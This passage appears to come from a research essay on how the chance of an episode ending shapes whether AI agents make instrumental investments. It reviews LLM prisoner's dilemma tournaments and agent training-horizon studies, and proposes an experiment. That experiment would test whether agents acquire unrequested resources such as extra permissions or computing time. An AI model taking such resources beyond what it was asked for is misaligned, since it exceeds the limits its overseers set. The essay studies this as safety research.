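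Suppose the partner cooperates until the other player's first defection, then defects for the rest of the match. A player who cooperates gets 3 points this round instead of 5, but also gets 3 instead of 1 in every later round. This is an investment of 2 points with a build time of one round and a benefit of 2 points per round. If the match ends with probability p after each round, the break-even formula gives a net payoff of

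2(1−p)/p − 2,

which is positive when p is below 50%. Some partners are more forgiving and simply copy the player's last move, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. A player can then defect once and restore cooperation after one bad round, so steady cooperation is the best choice only when p is below a third.

Cooperation is an imperfect stand-in for acquiring resources. It takes only one round to start bringing a benefit, and random endings discourage such quick investments least. Unlike a tool's benefit, that of cooperation depends on how another player reacts. Developers also train models to be helpful and fair, so a model may cooperate without regard to later rounds, and the same training may make it reluctant to take resources. People have also written so much about this game that a model may know how a player is expected to behave.

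### Models that know the chance of ending

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments, most of which began with 24 players: two copies each of ten fixed strategies and two language models. Everyone played everyone else, and strategies that scored well gained copies over five phases. Each model received a prompt with the payoffs, the chance of ending and the moves so far, and had to reply with a reason and a move. Matches also stopped after 30 rounds, but even with a 10% chance of ending, only about 5% lasted that long.

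The table shows the value of cooperating with the unforgiving partner described above, ignoring the 30-round cap, alongside how often the two more advanced models cooperated overall.

| Chance of ending | Net gain from cooperating | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +16 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | +4 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | −1.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini cooperated in most rounds when cooperation was worthwhile and almost never when it wasn't. This helped it in the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, where it grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. OpenAI's model had no players left in that tournament by the third phase.

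The OpenAI model seems to have played much the same strategy whatever the chance of ending. After a partner had exploited it, the model cooperated 16%, 19% and 17% of the time in the three tournaments. Its cooperation rate probably rose to 96% because it had less to retaliate against, rather than because it became more trusting. With a 75% chance of ending, three quarters of matches last only one round, so most moves are opening moves, made before the partner has had a chance to exploit it.

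The models gave reasons for nearly 32,000 moves. Two other language models classified a random tenth of these reasons, and in the cases where they agreed, Gemini had mentioned the time horizon in about 95% and OpenAI's model in 76%. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning affected the moves, and the figures give some support for this. With a 25% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated in 63% of the moves where it mentioned the horizon and in 82% of the others. With a 10% chance, it cooperated at almost the same rate whether or not it mentioned the horizon. But something else, such as a partner's defection, could have prompted both the remark and the move.

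The researchers ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as some strategies died out. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Tests of newer models

In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, in a similar game. They varied the chance of ending from 30% to 5% per round. Most models earned their highest average payoff per round when matches were expected to last about 13 rounds, and results for longer matches were mixed.

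The payoffs in this game help explain why there was no sharper change. Mutual cooperation gave a player 2 points, mutual defection 0, and defecting against a cooperator 3. Cooperating with the unforgiving partner therefore means giving up 1 point now for 2 points in each later round, which is worthwhile when the chance of ending is below 67%. The experiment could show whether models play better in longer matches, but every setting was far below that threshold, so a calculating player never had a reason to stop cooperating.

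Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in games with a known length, usually ten rounds. The games did not end at random, but the results show whether models use information about when a game will end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than 54% of the time up to round 9, then never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated close to 100% of the time at the start and 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people in the last round of similar experiments.

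Claude's cooperation fell from 100% to 57%, but much of that decline could be retaliation rather than a response to the approaching end. Claude played against fixed strategies, some of which defect often, and it cooperated only 4.5% of the time after an opponent had defected. The cooperation that remained in round 10 can't have been an investment, because there was no later round in which Claude could benefit from it.

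Affonso also found large changes between versions of models from the same company. Cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. Even the same model can behave differently between experiments. GPT-4o mini cooperated 50% of the time in Affonso's experiment and about 88% in two of the tournaments that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran. A designer can't assume that a response to the horizon in one model or setting will appear in another.

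*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of the same decision with and without a future. The researchers gave seven families of small open models identical records of past play. One version of the prompt announced the final round. The other stated a 99% chance of another round, said that the other players would later see the model's actions, and told the model to maximise its long-run points. The difference in the models' choices therefore reflects all these instructions together, and the chance of continuing might account for only part of it.

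In a game where players share a limited resource, models showed restraint in 59% of their choices when the prompt included a future, up from 44% when it did not. The increase was 6 percentage points in models with only basic training on text, 14 after training on example answers, and 25 after further training on preferences or rewards. Later training seems to have made the models more responsive to a possible future in this game. In another game, where players chose whether to contribute to a common pool, the prompt made almost no difference, with 74% contributing in the final round and 73% otherwise. A player who cared only about points would have contributed nothing in the final round.

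In a separate test of the common-pool game, each model made its choices both with and without records from real matches. Averaged over the different versions, showing the record lowered contributions by about 16 points, a larger effect than that of the prompt with a future, which raised them by about 9.

### Random endings compared with fixed lengths

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave six models a prisoner's dilemma that the economist Pedro Dal Bó had used with people in 2005. Some games ended at random and others ended after a known number of rounds, but both kinds had the same average length. The table shows how often people and models cooperated.

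| Average length | People, random ending | People, fixed length | Models, random ending | Models, fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 9% | 10% | 33% | 16% |
| 2 rounds | 27% | 10% | 38% | 21% |
| 4 rounds | 38% | 21% | 38% | 24% |

People cooperated more in games with random endings than in fixed-length games once the average length was two rounds or more. The expected number of later rounds can't explain this, because a four-round game and a random game averaging four rounds both have three more rounds expected after the first. The difference is probably an end effect, since only the fixed-length games have a known last round.

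An average length of one round means that the game always ends after the first round, so the two versions should produce the same behaviour, as they did in people. The models cooperated twice as often in the version with a "random" ending. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to prompts that mention a possible future, but two Claude models account for nearly all of the gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in every one-round game with a "random" ending and in 38% of those with a fixed length. The other four models averaged 9% cooperation in both versions.

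Those four models did not follow the human pattern in longer games either. When games ended at random, they cooperated 20% of the time in games averaging two rounds and 14% in games averaging four. When the length was fixed, they cooperated 16% and 18% of the time. Each model made at most 32 choices in the one-round games of each type, so small differences between models mean little.

People may also need practice before they respond properly to the chance of ending. Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette reported in 2011 that people cooperate more when another round is more likely, but Liu and colleagues note that this happened after the participants gained experience. The models in these tests received a description of the chance of ending and the history of the current match, but their makers may never have trained them in games that end at random.

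Games with random endings can also differ greatly in design. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), the first 200 rounds are certain, and the game then has a 75% chance of continuing to each further round. The average length is 203 rounds, so the random ending does not discount anything before round 201. An agent doesn't know which round will be the last, but at round 1 it has almost no reason to hurry.

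In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier description of a game as having a random length. Every match had lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number. The models kept cooperating 89% to 95% of the time up to the last round, as we would expect if they didn't know when the game would end. They also reported that a limit on answer length had cut some models off before they chose a move. The software had then silently filled in a fixed move, which could be mistaken for a strategic choice.

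### Two accounts of what training leaves behind

Suppose a designer trains the parcel robot with a 5% chance that each step ends the episode, so that it learns not to build its tool, and then deploys the robot where the chance is only 1%. Building the tool would now gain the robot 70 units, but whether it builds the tool depends on what it learned in training.

The policy may have learned a fixed discount, so that the robot still treats distant rewards as if each step had a 5% chance of being the last and does not build the tool. Alternatively, the policy may estimate the horizon from its surroundings and plan accordingly. The robot would then build the tool if, for example, it received a message that the shift would be long.

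Training with a single chance of ending doesn't favour either kind of policy, because both do the same thing in every training episode and earn the same return. Varying the chance favours policies that read the horizon, if the agent can see a cue to the current chance. In the earlier coin-toss example, a robot that knew the result gained more on average than one that didn't.

A small network that receives only the state of the sorting line can't respond to a message about the length of its shift. A language model can, because it was trained on text about deadlines, budgets and probabilities before the training with random endings. It could plausibly learn a short-sighted habit from random endings and still override it when a prompt makes clear that there is plenty of time.

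Some habits persist when nothing signals a change. The models that Ma and colleagues trained with a 5% discount per turn used fewer turns and completed fewer tasks than the undiscounted ones, even in tests with no risk of random termination. Training with random token budgets also shortened reasoning, even when the model could use its full budget. These results fit a fixed discount, but they don't rule out that the models adjust to the horizon they infer, because the tests gave them no cue to take longer.

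### Training on short runs and testing on long ones

Developers often train agents with a shorter episode limit than they use later. This is an imperfect test of whether the habit lasts, because an agent that has never practised the later part of a task may fail there for reasons unrelated to how it values the future.

In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to complete 4-step tasks perfectly by imitating correct actions, but it succeeded on only 25% of 8-step tasks and none of the 16-step tasks. Even when the researchers supplied the correct earlier actions, the model chose the right next action only 69% of the time after step 4 in the 8-step tasks, and 50% of the time in the 16-step tasks.

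Those error rates are enough to explain the failures. If each step has a 69% chance of being right, the chance of getting four in a row right is about 22%, close to the observed 25%. For twelve steps at 50% each, it is about 0.03%. The model also learned by imitation, with no rewards to discount, so the experiment shows that it lacked a skill and gives no evidence that it preferred quick results.

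A different confound appears in *From Player to Master*, in which Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write notes that helped another model play a series of games against the same opponent. They trained one version on two-game series and another on five-game series, then tested both on series of ten. The version trained on five-game series did better, and its lead grew as the games went on.

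The longer series probably helped because it gave the model practice in revising notes after several games. The gain does not show that longer training makes an agent more far-sighted, because Cai and colleagues credited each set of notes only with the result of the very next game, whatever the length of the series. Both versions therefore had the same, extremely short horizon in their training signal.

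In another experiment on poker, crediting the notes with all later results made the model worse. It gained an average of 0.61 chips per game over five games, compared with 2.03 when the notes were credited with only the next game's result. Cai and colleagues blame the luck of later deals, which makes it harder to tell which notes helped. An objective that covers more of the future can thus produce a worse policy if the extra rewards are noisy.

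In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent with 9 billion parameters to fix software bugs in at most 60 turns, then allowed it up to 150 turns in tests. They used the shorter limit in training to reduce the cost of collecting training runs. Standard training raised the share of bugs the model fixed on one benchmark from 42.2% to 47.8%, so what it learned was still useful with the longer limit. But they didn't train a model with the 150-turn limit for comparison, so we can't tell whether that would have worked better.

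Running tests resembles an instrumental investment because it uses up turns but helps an agent find mistakes before it submits its work. The average number of test runs per attempt fell from 2.9 in the first ten updates of the first pass through the training tasks to 1.6 in the first ten updates of the second. The turn limit could explain this drop, since the average training attempt took 52 of the 60 available turns. Tang and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause, and the counts cover only training. Counting test runs in the 150-turn evaluations would show whether the model went back to testing more when it had more turns.

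The effect of a turn limit also depends on how training handles attempts that reach it. Tang and colleagues excluded these attempts when they measured how many were usable for training, following earlier work that drops them from the update. If training does this, a slow strategy gets no credit, but it also doesn't receive the penalty it would get from a random ending treated as termination. The 60-turn limit may therefore discourage slow work less than it seems to.

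The same study also trained some models with hints about which code to change and how to change it. Their training attempts averaged 34 turns instead of 52, since they had less need to search for the fault. Without the hints, they fixed 45.4% of the bugs, which was less than the 47.8% for standard training but more than before any training. They also had half as many training attempts as the standard model. They may have learned to skip the search, a habit that became unhelpful without the hints, or they may have had too little practice at searching.

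Training on long runs can leave a habit too. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared command-line agents trained at horizons from 4K to 16K. On one task, the 8K agent succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and averaged 13 steps, while the 16K agent succeeded in 3 of 8 and averaged 23. In failed attempts at another task, the 16K agent often had a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, and kept making corrections until it broke the script.

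Each agent made only eight attempts, so the difference in success could easily be chance. But the pattern also appeared across tasks, where 89% of the 8K agent's successful runs finished within 20 steps, compared with 81% of the 16K agent's. The 16K agent persisted whether or not the task called for it, which fits a fixed habit better than a sensible estimate of the work remaining. However, this persistence is weak evidence of how an agent would weigh an early sacrifice against a later benefit.

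Some developers use a horizon schedule, which starts with short time limits and lengthens them as the agent improves. *KLong* (2026) introduced an agent for very long tasks that first learned from pieces of long runs and then trained with progressively longer limits. The agent did substantially better than strong competitors. Even if the early short limits made it short-sighted, it could evidently do long tasks by the end of training. But because its final training used long limits, its performance doesn't show what would have happened if training had stopped early.

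### An experiment that would separate the accounts

None of these experiments both varied the chance of ending in training and measured whether agents acquired resources. Researchers could do both by training copies of the same model on a task like the parcel robot's, where building a tool breaks even at a 3.5% chance of ending per step. Some copies would train with a 1% chance per step and others with 5%, and none would be able to see or influence when an episode ends. The researchers would then test each group at the other group's chance. The accounts predict the following.

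| Training | Test | Fixed discount | Horizon reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1%, stated in the prompt | does not build | builds |
| 5% | 1%, not stated | does not build | does not build at first |
| 1% | 5%, stated in the prompt | builds | does not build |
| 1% | 5%, not stated | builds | builds at first |

The tests with a stated chance of ending distinguish the accounts, but a model might also adjust only partway to the stated horizon. Researchers could measure this by stating several different chances and finding where the model starts or stops building. If a model trained at 5% switched at a stated chance of 2% instead of the correct 3.5%, it would be responding to the stated chance but still discounting too much.

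The researchers should first teach every copy to build and use the tool when told to, and check before the main test that it still can. A copy that builds on request but not by choice probably has the skill. Another group could train with an explicit discount factor of 0.95 instead of random endings. Its expected values would match those of the 5% group, but it would practice on many more late steps, so a difference between the groups would show how much that extra practice matters.

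The experiment should include investments with different build times, because an agent could give up slow projects and still invest in quick ones. It should also offer resources that nobody asked the agent to acquire, such as extra permissions or computing time. A model might follow the break-even formula for an ordinary tool but not take the extra permissions because its other training discouraged it. About 100 test runs per condition would usually detect a difference of 20 percentage points between two trained models. The experiment would also need several independently trained copies in each group, because training the same model twice can produce different habits.
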